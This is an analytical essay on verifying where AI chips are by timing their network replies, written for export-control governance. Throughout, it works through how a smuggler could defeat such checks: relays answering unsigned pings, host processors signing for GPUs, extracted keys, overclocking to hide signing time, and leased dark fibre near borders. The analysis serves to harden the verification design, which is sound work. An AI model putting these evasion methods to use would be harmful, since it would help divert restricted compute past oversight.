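VerLoc, a system that Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published in 2022, produces a best guess of a device's location. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), it adjusts a trial position step by step until the position fits the distance estimates from all the landmark servers as well as possible. IAPS reports a median error of less than 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmark servers drawn from a network of 3,500. Brass and Aarne mention newer algorithms with a median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful and well placed. These are good results for finding a device, but half of the guesses are worse than the median, and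 the median doesn't show how much worse.

CPV, which AbdelRahman Abdou and colleagues published in 2015, is closer to what export control needs because it tests a claimed location. It uses the geometry of triangles to judge whether a device is inside a given region, and it estimates the outward and return delays separately instead of halving the RTT. Separate estimates make a position estimate more accurate, but the basic distance limit can be calculated without them. Sheng and colleagues point out that CPV assumes the device can't add delay, but a smuggler who controls the building can add it.

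Sheng and colleagues' system, BFT-PoLoc, reports an "uncertainty", which is the greatest distance between a device's declared location and any place where it could actually be. To test the system, they pinged 450 devices across the United States from 37 landmark servers in commercial clouds, 34 of which were also in the United States. The devices belonged to RIPE Atlas, a public network of small probes that measure the internet. In another run, they used 450 RIPE Atlas devices as the landmark servers.

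The uncertainty was below 100 km for about 20% of the devices with 22 servers, 25% with 37 and 45% with 450. It was below 1,000 km for 80%, 85% and 95% respectively. IAPS's design document cites the 450-server run as showing precision similar to VerLoc's 100 km, which is too generous, since more than half of the devices did not reach that precision.

How far these results apply to AI chips is uncertain. The probes couldn't run the team's software, so they answered ordinary pings without signing their replies. Their connections also vary, and many are probably worse than a data centre's. I expect data centres to do better on average, and the little evidence available supports this.

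That evidence comes from Alpay and Alpay, who tested rented data-centre GPUs in June 2026. They had 169 RIPE Atlas probes around the world time their connections to a machine containing an Nvidia B200, a recent Blackwell chip. They discarded one probe because it reported an impossibly short delay for its registered position. Using the others, they placed the machine within 44 km of its declared data centre. The nearest probe had an RTT of 0.79 milliseconds, so its disc had a radius of 79 km. For a V100, a much older chip, the nearest useful probe was further away and the result was 270 km. In both cases the discs excluded all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

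An earlier run was much less precise. A rented machine in Sofia got replies from 30 reference points, and the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km. This excluded nine of the 11 false locations, including Singapore and New York, but could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay's tests are encouraging for honest sites, but they involved only a few rented machines, and nobody was trying to cheat. The false locations were also mostly on other continents. The probes timed the connection to the host machine, and the researchers identified the GPU separately by tiny differences in its memory timings, without using Nvidia's attestation key. The earlier prototype on H100s used the chip's own ability to prove its identity, but IAPS calls the prototype "rudimentary" and gives no accuracy figure. There is no precise figure for Nvidia's software either. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops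 location tracking for AI chips* says only that its accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services.

### How many landmark servers, and at what cost?

Extra servers help mainly when one is close to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement is usually very imprecise but can be very precise if the landmark is nearby, and suggests that another secure device could serve as the landmark. One server in the same city as a large data centre would probably improve the location measurement for that site more than a hundred servers on other continents.

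Brass and Aarne base their estimate of several dozen servers for less than $1 million on tentative costs of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. On those figures, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

In September 2026, IAPS estimated that the network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and that firmware development would cost less than $1 million. Even the low end of the network estimate is nearly ten times the $260,000 a year needed to run 40 servers at $6,500 each.

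Brass and Aarne's low estimate of the number of servers seems plausible for South America or Western Europe, since China is so far away that even a slow reply can rule it out. I doubt it would be enough for East Asia. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, 37 servers in and around one large country still left 15% of honest devices with an uncertainty above 1,000 km. Even the higher estimate would cost little compared with the chips, so there is little reason to install too few servers to save money.

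Using public probes would be even cheaper, but a verifier has to know where its landmarks are. One of the 169 probes in the B200 test apparently had the wrong registered position. If one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, a server listed in Kuala Lumpur but really in Shenzhen would clear every chip in Shenzhen. A hacked server could do the same by reporting false times. IAPS cites an experiment in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km.

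Sheng and colleagues guard against this by ignoring a fixed share of the tightest limits in each direction, so that a few dishonest servers can't determine the result. This causes more errors, because some discarded limits come from honest servers that were close to the device. They report an error rate of 12% when the system must tolerate 2% of its servers being dishonest. A government that runs its own well-guarded servers could discard fewer measurements, but it would still be wise to check that a second server's measurement agrees before clearing a large site.

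### Where to set the time limit

To reject every chip in restricted territory that connects over fibre, a verifier can set the time limit just below the minimum RTT from the nearest such territory. Even a chip there with the best possible fibre connection would then fail, but so would chips in permitted locations whose connections are too slow to meet the limit.

How hard the time limit is to meet depends on how far away the nearest excluded country is. Kuala Lumpur is almost 1,900 km from the nearest part of China, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could accept replies that take up to 18 milliseconds, and an honest data centre in the same city should rarely have trouble meeting that limit. The limits are much harder to meet in Seoul. *AI compute governance* puts the city about 385 km from China and 38 km from North Korea, which means time limits of roughly 3.9 and 0.38 milliseconds. The typical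 RTT between Microsoft's two data-centre regions in South Korea was 10 milliseconds in mid-2024, so a landmark server in one region could not rule out either country for a chip in the other region.

The verifier could accept slower replies, on the assumption that real connections from the restricted country are slow too. With a time limit of 30 milliseconds, a server in Osaka would still catch the Shanghai chip, whose reply takes 48.5 milliseconds. But it would miss a chip in Shanghai if the smuggler chose an unusually direct connection.

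Sheng and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. They assigned false locations in the mainland United States to 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico, then looked for a cut-off that would separate these from devices whose claimed locations were true. The cut-off applied to the uncertainty, which is a distance, but raising it has the same effect as raising a time limit.

| Landmark servers | Largest uncertainty accepted | Honest devices flagged | False claims missed |
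|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,000 km | 20% | none |
| 37 | 1,000 km | 15% | none |
| 450 | 1,000 km | 5% | none |
| 450 | 1,500 km | 2% | 10% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 data centres have secretly sent their chips to a restricted country. At these rates, a check with 450 servers and the 1,000 km cut-off would catch all 20 but also flag 49 honest sites. Raising the cut-off to 1,500 km would reduce the false alarms to about 20, but the check would miss two of the diversions. With only 22 servers and the 1,000 km cut-off, there would be 196 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

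Real rates could be quite different, since the devices in the study were not data centres and the cheats made no special effort. I would still choose the stricter cut-off, because a false alarm takes up some staff time and annoys a customer, while a missed diversion could involve thousands of chips. The stricter cut-off only works if officials respond to an alarm by asking questions before they impose any penalty. If a company automatically lost its export licence over a late reply, officials would soon come under pressure to loosen the cut-off.

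False alarms should also come in groups. All the chips in a building usually share its internet connection, so a bad route would delay replies from thousands of them at once, and one investigation could deal with all the alarms. IAPS suggests tracing the packets' route, checking it against known network maps and asking the internet provider. If the cause is a permanent detour, the verifier can install a landmark server closer to the site or on the same provider's network.

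Recording that the site is always slow and raising its time limit could ruin the check, although it would be cheaper. If officials give a site in Seoul a limit of 40 milliseconds because of a bad route, that allows for 4,000 km of fibre, so the operator could move the chips to Shanghai and still pass.

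## Can a relay answer for a chip that is somewhere else?

A short round-trip time shows that whatever sent the reply is nearby, but that may not be the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves his chips from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer behind. The computer can answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within a millisecond or two. It could also act as a relay, passing the server's challenges to the chips in Shenzhen and their replies back, much as a VPN does. Neither trick works if every timed reply has to contain a fresh signature that only the chip can make. Some published descriptions of delay checks don't clearly require this, and without it a relay could defeat the check.

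### The challenge and the reply

At the factory, the manufacturer stores a private attestation key in the chip and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to that chip. Anyone with the certificate can check the chip's signatures, but producing a signature requires the private key. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key that location checks would need.

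Once the chip is installed, the owner has to open the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers, because firewalls normally block pings from outside. In IAPS's design document, the chip then sets up an encrypted connection to one landmark server, and the two check each other's certificates. That server sends the chip's internet address to the other landmark servers in range of the chip's claimed location, and each of them connects to the chip and takes its own measurements.

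In the simplest secure version of the measurement, the server picks a long random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs it and returns the signature. The server notes the time again, checks the signature against the certificate and converts the RTT into a distance.

The number has to be different each time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that an owner could otherwise record one answer, move the chip and send the recording whenever the server asked. If the server chose from a short list of numbers, the owner could record the answer to every one before the move. A 128-bit number has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody could record all the answers.

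The check's reliability also depends on whose clock it uses. Brass and Aarne mention a variant in which the chip starts the exchange by sending the current time, and the landmark server compares this with the time of arrival. An owner who managed to set the chip's clock five milliseconds fast would shorten the apparent one-way delay by the same amount, and the chip would look 1,000 km closer. They warn that accurate clocks on the chip create their own security problems, and suggest that the landmark server could do all the timekeeping.

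The signature lets the check detect fakes that some physical inspections could miss. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to IAPS, the alleged scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. A replica has no key, so it can't answer a challenge. IAPS suggests that after checking serial numbers, inspectors could have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

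### The host processor is already a relay

A GPU can't run this exchange by itself, because the server's central processing unit (CPU), called the host processor, runs the operating system and the network connection. The host receives the challenge, passes it to the GPU, collects the signature and sends it back. It is in effect a relay inside the same server, and the owner can run any software on it.

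The design document from IAPS therefore says the host should only pass on messages the GPU has signed. It must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials, use them remotely or generate signed messages itself. If it could, the owner could remove the GPUs from the server in Kuala Lumpur and ship them to Shenzhen, while the host stayed switched on and kept signing messages for them.

The same thing could happen if the key belonged to the server instead of the GPU. Many servers have a security module on the motherboard that can sign messages, but its signature only proves where the motherboard is. Alpay and Alpay's tests, which timed the host and identified the GPU separately, have a similar weakness, because a smuggler could try to keep the host in one country and the GPU in another.

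Some newer products limit how far apart the CPU and GPU can be, which IAPS counts as an extra protection. An H100 in an ordinary server doesn't have this protection, so the check depends on the GPU's signature.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act sometimes reassure customers that they would control the software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it as "transparent and controlled by the chip's owner". That is a good answer to fears of spyware, and owner control does no harm if the software only carries messages. But it would be a serious weakness if the software could answer a timed message without the GPU.

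### A relay cannot bring a distant chip closer

Now suppose that the host can't sign and the smuggler sets up a relay near the landmark server. Call the server L, the relay R and the chip C. The challenge travels from L to R and then from R to C. By the triangle inequality, two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third:

LR + RC ≥ LC

The chip can't sign the number before it arrives, and nothing else can sign it. The reply therefore has to start at C, and it travels at least the distance LC on its way back to L. The whole trip is at least twice LC, which at 200 km per millisecond gives:

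RTT in milliseconds ≥ 2 × LC / 200 = LC / 100

This is the same limit that applies to a chip with no relay. It does not depend on where the relay is, whether next door to the landmark server or on another continent. Additional relays only add legs to the route, and any time they spend handling the message makes the RTT longer.

Suppose the relay is 5 km from the server in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is 2,500 km away in Shenzhen. The signed reply takes at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, and the time limit there can be as low as 18 milliseconds. Under that limit the chip fails, even though the relay could have answered in well under a millisecond.

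*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce AI rules, slightly understates this protection when it says a cheat "would need to relay signals at light speed". Even a perfect relay at light speed couldn't fully hide the distance. If the verifier's formula assumes the speed of light in fibre, a relay running at the faster vacuum speed would make the chip look closer than it is, so a chip 1,500 km away might look 1,000 km away. If the formula uses the vacuum speed, the relay would gain nothing.

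The proof is about distances, but on the real internet a detour through a third machine can be faster than a bad direct route. In Brass and Aarne's data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, although the cities are less than 900 km apart and ideal fibre would take about 9. A round trip between Shanghai and Osaka took only 48.5. A relay in Osaka with an ordinary connection to Seoul would probably save a lot of time, but it still couldn't get the total below 9 milliseconds.

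A relay therefore can't beat a time limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but it might beat a looser limit that assumes slow connections from the restricted country. Leased private fibre would do this more reliably. IAPS's claim that VPNs and proxies "cannot defeat the verification system" is correct if replies are signed and the limit is based on the speed of light, but too strong if the limit is calibrated on ordinary traffic.

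The argument also assumes that the attestation key stays in the chip. If somebody extracted it, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign for the chip in Shenzhen, and the limit would apply to the computer's location rather than the chip's. Brass and Aarne state this assumption but leave the detailed cryptographic design to later work, including where to keep the keys and whether the chip and the server should both prove their identities.

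### Signing time can hide distance

Even if the key is safe, the delay the server measures includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes five milliseconds, a chip next door to the landmark server could appear to be up to 500 km away. This might not matter in Kuala Lumpur, where the limit of 18 milliseconds leaves plenty of room. In Seoul, every honest chip would fail, because the reply must arrive within about 3.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

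The verifier could subtract the five milliseconds, but only if the chip can't sign any faster. If the owner can get the signature in two milliseconds, by leaving the chip otherwise idle or raising its clock speed, the three milliseconds saved let him move the chip 300 km further away without changing the result. A long signing time does little harm if it is constant, but each millisecond of uncertainty about the fastest possible time lets a smuggler move the chip another 100 km.

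A GPU that is busy training may sometimes be slow to sign, but the verifier keeps only the shortest RTT, which should be close to the chip's best. The manufacturer could measure the fastest signing time for each model of chip, and the verifier could subtract slightly less than that from the RTT to be safe. The manufacturer would need to repeat the measurement after firmware updates, since these could make signing faster.

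Even if signing takes under a millisecond, as *AI compute governance* guesses, that time isn't negligible at the precision some supporters promise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), which corresponds to 0.8 milliseconds of RTT. A signing time of a full millisecond would exceed that unless the verifier could safely subtract most of it. A full attestation report, which also covers the chip's software, presumably takes longer than a bare signature.

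Tee and Happel's proposal shows how severe the problem can be. It would identify a GPU by its physical quirks, so that a stolen key would be useless. The landmark server would send a random seed, and the GPU would run a short program in which its many processing units race to update a counter. Tiny manufacturing differences make the order in which they succeed vary from chip to chip, so that order serves as a fingerprint. On rented H200s, each run took about 2.9 seconds.

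A signal in ideal fibre could reach the far side of the Earth and return in about 200 milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 7% faster could therefore answer from anywhere in the world and still match the expected total time. The round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen would take only 25 milliseconds, so a speed-up of less than 1% would be enough. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might optimise the program or overclock the chip, and that irregular running times could hide a move even if he did neither. Their experiment tested whether the fingerprints could tell 24 GPUs apart, but not whether the server could also locate them. A fingerprint of this length might still be useful as a separate identity check, alongside a much faster exchange to measure distance.

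### A helper can answer an unsigned ping

If the chip proves its identity first and the server then times plain pings, signing time no longer affects the measurement, but there is no guarantee that the same chip answers the pings.

Some descriptions of the check seem to authenticate the chip before timing begins, rather than in each timed reply. GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, describe a signature that lets the chip connect to trusted servers, which then send pings and time them. IAPS's September 2026 paper calls pings "empty messages used to measure round-trip time", although elsewhere it refers to a cryptographic challenge and response. IAPS's earlier design document treats authentication and delay measurement as separate steps. It says the server makes a secure connection before it starts timing, but doesn't say whether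 the GPU signs each timed reply.

An empty message contains no random number to sign, so any computer can answer it. A relay in Kuala Lumpur could forward the identity check, which isn't timed, to the real chip in Shenzhen for signing, and then answer the timed pings itself. The landmark server would receive a valid signature and measure an RTT of about a millisecond, so it would wrongly place the chip in Kuala Lumpur. More landmark servers wouldn't help, because the first server would give them the relay's address.

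Encrypting the pings may not stop a relay from answering for the chip. An encrypted connection uses temporary keys, and if the host processor holds them, the owner can copy them to the relay without extracting the attestation key. The temporary keys may expire within minutes, but the owner could supply new ones each time the chip authenticates.

This attack would also need little extra hardware to scale. The relay does very little work for each chip, so one machine could probably answer for thousands of chips that are meant to be in the same building.

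*The Chip Security Act* (GeoComply and the American Security Fund, 2026) claims that it is "physically impossible" to make a chip look closer than it is. Physics guarantees this only for messages that must travel to the chip. If a relay can answer a ping, the delay doesn't show how far away the chip is.

### Distance bounding ties the two parts together

Cryptographers studied this problem long before anyone proposed verifying the location of AI chips. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), Stefan Brands and David Chaum considered a computer that controls the entrance to a building and must check that the person identifying himself is no more than a few metres away. A correct password or signature isn't enough, because somebody much further away might have sent it by radio.

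In a distance fraud, a dishonest device acts alone and replies before the challenge arrives, so that it appears closer than it is. In a mafia fraud, a criminal relays messages between an honest device and a verifier. Yvo Desmedt and his colleagues described this attack in the late 1980s. In the usual example, a customer pays in a mafia-owned restaurant while the owner's accomplice in a jeweller's shop uses the relayed signals to pay with the customer's identity. In a terrorist fraud, the owner of a distant device gives a helper near the verifier enough information to pass the check once, but not the permanent key.

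An owner who uses a relay to pass on signed challenges is attempting a mafia fraud, with the chip as the honest device. If the relay answers the pings itself, using temporary keys from the owner, the attack is much closer to a terrorist fraud.

Brands and Chaum's solution leaves the slow signature outside the timed part but makes it cover what happened there. Adapted to an AI chip, it would work like this:

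1. Before the timing starts, the chip picks a secret random string and sends the landmark server a commitment to it. This is like a sealed envelope, since the server can't read the string yet and the chip can't change it later.
2. The server starts its clock and sends a random challenge. The chip flips the bits of the challenge wherever its secret string has a 1, leaves the others alone and immediately sends back the result. The server stops its clock.
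3. The chip reveals the secret string and signs a record of the challenge and the reply. The server checks the signature, and that the string matches both the commitment and the reply.

The chip can't reply early because the correct reply depends on the challenge. Without the commitment, it could send any reply early and later choose a secret string to match it. A helper near the landmark server doesn't know the secret string during the timed part, so it has to guess every bit. A wrong guess won't match the record that the chip signs afterwards. The helper's chance of guessing correctly is about one in a million with 20 bits and negligible with 128.

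Signing can now take several seconds without making the chip look any further away. Flipping bits takes almost no time, though the message still has to pass from the host to the GPU and back. In Brands and Chaum's version the two sides exchange one bit at a time, because a microsecond of delay would add about 150 metres to a distance measured by radio, which is too much for a check at a door. Over fibre, a microsecond adds only 100 metres to a limit of hundreds of kilometres, so a chip could answer a whole string of bits at once.

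Some later designs do without the signature. In 2005 Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn proposed a version for cheap radio tags, in which the tag and the reader use a shared key to calculate two strings of answers in advance. Each challenge bit selects the string the tag answers from. A relay can send the tag guessed challenges beforehand, which raises its chance of getting each bit right from a half to three quarters. Reducing its overall chance of success to one in a million therefore takes about 48 bits instead of 20. The extra bits matter little if the messages are short, but sharing a secret key with every landmark server would make a break-in at one of them more serious.

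For AI chips, the most important condition is that the secret string stays inside the GPU until the timed part is over. If the host generates the string or flips the bits for the GPU, the owner can send the string to a helper in Kuala Lumpur and defeat the protection. Nvidia would therefore have to put the fast reply in the GPU's protected firmware rather than in software on the host.

The host's part of the exchange could instead run in a protected area of the CPU that even the owner can't read. Brass and Aarne cite a 2021 system by Jiang and colleagues that used such areas, built with Intel's SGX, at both ends of the connection. But this would prove only that the CPU was near the landmark server. The CPU would then have to check that the GPU was in the same machine and not at the other end of a long network link. Putting the CPU and GPU in one package would make that much easier.

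Researchers have also tried to stop terrorist fraud by designing the protocol so that a helper with enough information to pass could work out the permanent key. This should deter someone who lends an access card to an accomplice and wants it back. It wouldn't deter a covert programme that owned both the chip and the helper, because the programme would benefit from having the key. The programme would still have to get the chip to release useful information, so the protection has to come from the chip.

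Sheng and colleagues also add signatures and hashes to pings in BFT-PoLoc. For an AI chip in Malaysia, timing a signed challenge is probably good enough, because China is so far away that a few milliseconds of uncertainty don't matter. The extra work of distance bounding would be easier to justify in Seoul. In either place, if the check were only a plain ping after a signed login, a helper could pass it by answering the ping for the chip.

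### The H100 prototype

The main evidence that existing chips can do any of this is the H100 prototype, which IAPS calls rudimentary. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites working prototypes, in the plural, to argue that the method is feasible. Transformer says the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines.

None of the three says who built the prototype, gives signing times, RTTs or errors, or mentions any attempt to fool it with a relay. The builders may have measured all of these things, but without the results, the claim that the prototype worked is hard to interpret. It could mean that an H100 signed a fresh number while the landmark server timed it, or that the chip proved its identity and a program on the host then answered some unsigned pings. A demonstration with an honest operator would look much the same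 in both cases, but a relay would defeat only the second.

The prototype still suggests that a basic check is feasible on recent chips without new hardware. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that introducing the feature could take as little as six months. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". None of this shows that the check is secure against the chip's owner or precise enough for a case like Seoul.

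A fairly small experiment could answer much of the question. A tester would put an H100 in one country and a relay in another, close to a landmark server, then compare the RTT with and without the relay, first for signed challenges and then for any other message the system times. The tester would also record how long the chip takes to sign when it is idle, busy or running at a higher clock speed. Nvidia could run the same experiment for Fleet Intelligence and publish the results without revealing anything about its customers.

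An independent test of chip verification is planned, but it may not cover a relay answering for a chip elsewhere. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is installing its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The attacks are due to include faked attestation, hidden network routes and physical tampering, and one goal is to detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs.

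Lucid expects the project to take 18 months and has published no results from it. Its design gives each server an identity rooted in hardware and audits the server's location against that identity, but Lucid doesn't say that landmark servers will time the GPUs' replies. If the testers can remove the GPUs and the server still answers as before, the design will have the same weakness as one that lets a host sign for its GPU.

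## Can a chip just across a border pass as being on the permitted side?

A smuggler can't make a chip's reply travel faster than light, but he can make it travel faster than ordinary internet traffic, and some time limits are based on ordinary traffic speeds. Supporters of delay checks often claim that a cheat can add delay to the reply but never remove any. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues on this basis that tampering could only enlarge the area where the chip might be, which the verifier would notice. This is right for time limits based on the speed of light. For limits based on ordinary traffic, Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald, writing for IAPS in 2026, are right to warn that a smuggler could shorten the delay by using dark fibre.

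*Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) explains the reasoning behind Dorsey's claim. To shorten a reply, a cheat would have to speed up the network between his machine and the landmark server, or slow down the servers' own pings while they calibrate. The paper assumes he can do neither, since he controls only the links attached to his own machines. That assumption is reasonable for somebody at home who wants to watch foreign television, but less so for an organisation that can lease a private line ending close to the landmark server, because it then controls most of the route.

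Gondree and Peterson, who worked on locating cloud data, acknowledged in 2013 that dark fibre might undermine the same assumption in their method. According to Brass and Aarne, most of the literature makes this assumption without stating it.

### How much time a private line can save

Suppose officials in Kuala Lumpur set their time limit from experience with ordinary connections, where replies taking 30 milliseconds have never come from more than 1,500 km away. The nearest part of China is almost 1,900 km away, so they might accept any reply that arrives within 30 milliseconds. But a chip in Shenzhen, 2,500 km away, could answer over a straight private line in 25 milliseconds plus the time it takes to sign. It would pass, with a few milliseconds left over for bends in the cable. If the officials had used the physical limit of 18 milliseconds instead, the chip would fail no matter how much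 the smuggler spent on the line.

Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how much time dark fibre saves in practice. The saving can be no larger than the gap between the measured delay and the ideal one. The ordinary round trip between Osaka and Shanghai takes about 35 milliseconds longer than it would over ideal fibre, so dark fibre could save at most that much.

With the best possible fibre connection, a chip can pass whenever:

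distance in km / 100 + processing time in ms ≤ time limit in ms

The processing time includes signing and any delay in the network equipment along the way.

If the time limit is 3 milliseconds and a chip is 125 km from the landmark server, the signal needs 1.25 milliseconds for the round trip along a straight cable, which leaves 1.75 milliseconds for everything else. If processing takes half a millisecond, the cable can be 250 km long, twice the straight-line distance, and the chip still passes.

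A round trip over optical fibre to a chip 1,360 km away, the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, takes at least 13.6 milliseconds. That exceeds the limit by more than 10 milliseconds, even without the time the chip needs to sign its reply. Sending the signal by radio or laser at the vacuum speed of light would only cut the round trip to about 9.1 milliseconds.

The 3-millisecond limit therefore works very well against distant chips, but it can't distinguish a chip next to the server from a well-connected one 125 km away, and in a few places a restricted country is that close.

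### Gdansk and Kaliningrad

In Brass and Aarne's example, a Russian company installs chips in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and claims that they are in the Polish city of Gdansk. The paper's text gives the distance as roughly 100 km, but its cost estimate uses 78 miles, or about 125 km.

Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing a single strand of dark fibre would probably cost between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month. For this route, that comes to $7,800 to $117,000 a month, or about $94,000 to $1.4 million a year. They call their figures "gross estimates", and the range is wide because prices depend heavily on the region and on how much unused fibre it has. A state may pay less than even the lower figure, because challenges and replies are tiny and an organisation that already has a line between the two cities could add them to its other traffic at negligible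 cost. One line could also serve every chip in a building.

At the same rates, the line from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur would cost roughly $155,000 to $2.3 million a month. This estimate is even less certain because much of the route would be under the sea.

Besides the line, the company would need chips that had been sold to somebody in or near Gdansk, because a chip registered in Canada would still look badly out of place. Brass and Aarne think a central chip registry would help most here. It would force the company to acquire large numbers of chips registered close to their real location, instead of only having to make its chips appear to be somewhere outside Russia. Export officials could then pay special attention to large orders from little-known firms near a restricted border.

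The scheme would also leave traces. A carrier would have a record of the lease, and the cable would have to cross the border between Russia and Poland or run under the Baltic. The declared data centre in Gdansk would use far too little electricity for the chips it supposedly contained, and an inspector who asked to see them working would find them missing. If the chips had run in Gdansk first, the shortest measured RTT would rise by at least 1.25 milliseconds after the move and stay higher, although a change of internet provider could have the same effect.

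The route checks IAPS suggests for false alarms could also expose a private line. A tool called traceroute lists the routers a packet passes through and times the journey to each. Brass and Aarne think exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, could also help establish the path. A connection that is much faster than neighbouring connections, or that skips the routers they all use, would deserve a closer look.

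The records of outside providers are more reliable than the traceroute itself. Gill and colleagues found that location methods using routing data did worse than delay-only methods against a capable cheat, because he could invent routers inside his own network. In theory, a cheat whose network connects to the internet at three or more widely separated points could appear to be anywhere in the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats network-based methods as a supplement to other checks for similar reasons. It seems sensible to use route checks in this way, to decide which sites to inspect.

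### How strict can the time limit be near a border?

The direct way to counter a private line is to set the time limit for replies at the physical minimum. With a landmark server in Gdansk and a chip in the city of Kaliningrad, the verifier would reject any reply slower than 1.25 milliseconds plus the chip's fastest possible processing time. Chips that really are in Gdansk would also have to meet this limit, which is hard unless the server is very close to them.

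Moving the server doesn't make the two cities any easier to tell apart. Call the server L, the honest site in Gdansk G and the site in Kaliningrad K. The triangle inequality then gives:

LK − LG ≤ GK

At 100 km per millisecond of RTT, the fastest possible replies from Gdansk and Kaliningrad differ by at most 1.25 milliseconds, wherever the server is. If the server is 50 km west of Gdansk, chips in both cities need more time to reply than if it were in Gdansk.

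An honest chip therefore has only 1.25 milliseconds to spare for all the detours and queues on its connection. The route from Tokyo to Osaka would exceed this several times over, since its measured RTT is more than 5 milliseconds longer than the ideal. An honest chip is much more likely to pass if the server is in the same city. In Alpay and Alpay's tests of rented GPUs, the nearest probe to the B200 had a total RTT of 0.79 milliseconds, which would have been low enough for Gdansk. The V100 had no useful probe that close and would have failed.

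Denser landmarks help because honest chips can meet a strict limit when a server is nearby. Brass and Aarne want servers in several places within each city of interest, rather than in one or two data centres, and acknowledge that this would make the network considerably more expensive. At IAPS's figure of about $25,000 a year, a server still costs much less than the lowest estimate for the private line.

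Gdansk is a harder case than this suggests, for two reasons. The Kaliningrad region begins roughly halfway between the two cities, so a data centre just inside the Russian border would leave only about 0.6 milliseconds to spare. A radio link could also cover the 125 km and back in about 0.83 milliseconds, which is less than the minimum time over fibre. Brass and Aarne doubt that a cheat could easily exploit this, but the verifier has very little margin for error over so short a distance.

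### Which borders are a problem?

The table shows the physical limit for a server right next to the chip, before adding the chip's processing time. The distances for Taiwan and São Paulo are approximate.

| Permitted site | Restricted territory | Distance | Time limit over fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | North Korea | 38 km | 0.38 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad (city), Russia | 125 km | 1.25 ms |
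| West coast of Taiwan | Mainland China | 130 km at the narrowest point | 1.3 ms |
| Seoul | China | 385 km | 3.9 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | China | almost 1,900 km | 18 ms |
| São Paulo | Russia or China | over 10,000 km | 100 ms |

IAPS's design document calls for particularly dense coverage around the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. Taiwan is probably the more serious problem. North Korea is closer to Seoul than China is to Taiwan, but its internet connections are poor, so a large group of chips there would have trouble answering on time, and the traffic would look strange. China has plenty of fibre and engineers, and Chinese companies badly want the chips.

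Checking that chips are in Seoul is also easier if officials worry mainly about China's existing data-centre cities. Brass and Aarne put Qingdao about 600 km from Seoul, so a chip there would need at least 6 milliseconds to respond to a server in Seoul. A limit of 5 milliseconds would catch that chip and leave honest operators some room for network delays, but it would miss chips at a new site on the nearest part of the Chinese coast.

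This problem does not arise in São Paulo. A chip in Russia or China would need at least 100 milliseconds to respond to a landmark server there, while an honest chip in the same city as the server should rarely take nearly that long. The same is true of most of South America, Africa and Australia.

The design document suggests adding satellite positioning at sites too close to a border for timing to show which side they are on. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, offers digitally signed signals, so a receiver can reject forged messages. The site's owner would have to install an antenna with a clear view of the sky. The signatures would guard against the easy forgeries that make ordinary GPS unsuitable, and satellite positioning is easily precise enough to distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

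But the signal shows where the antenna is, and the chips could be at the other end of a long cable. Brass and Aarne also note that even encrypted satellite signals may be open to replay, in which somebody records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it elsewhere. A satellite receiver at a border site would therefore add less security than its precision suggests unless it had its own secure link to the GPUs and some protection against replay.

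*5G CATS* (2026) proposes using the 5G mobile network to limit where a chip could be. Its design includes a dedicated security chip that could also act against a GPU that failed the check, whereas internet pings only produce a report for an exporter, regulator or inspector to follow up. A link to a nearby mast would presumably avoid most of the detours that slow internet replies even when nobody is cheating. The design would require new hardware, so it can't help with GPUs already exported.

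### What can a cheat achieve by adding delay?

Adding delay is much easier than removing it, since the cheater only has to hold back the reply. Added delay can fool a verifier who is estimating a position, and Gill and colleagues measured how well this works.

They simulated the attack using real delays between 50 machines on PlanetLab, a research network. Each machine took a turn as the cheat and tried to appear in 50 false locations, 40 of them at American universities, while the other 49 machines served as landmarks. The verifier used constraint-based geolocation, which estimates a machine's location as the centre of the area where all the discs overlap. If the cheat slows its replies to the landmarks on one side, the discs around those landmarks grow and the estimated location moves away from that side.

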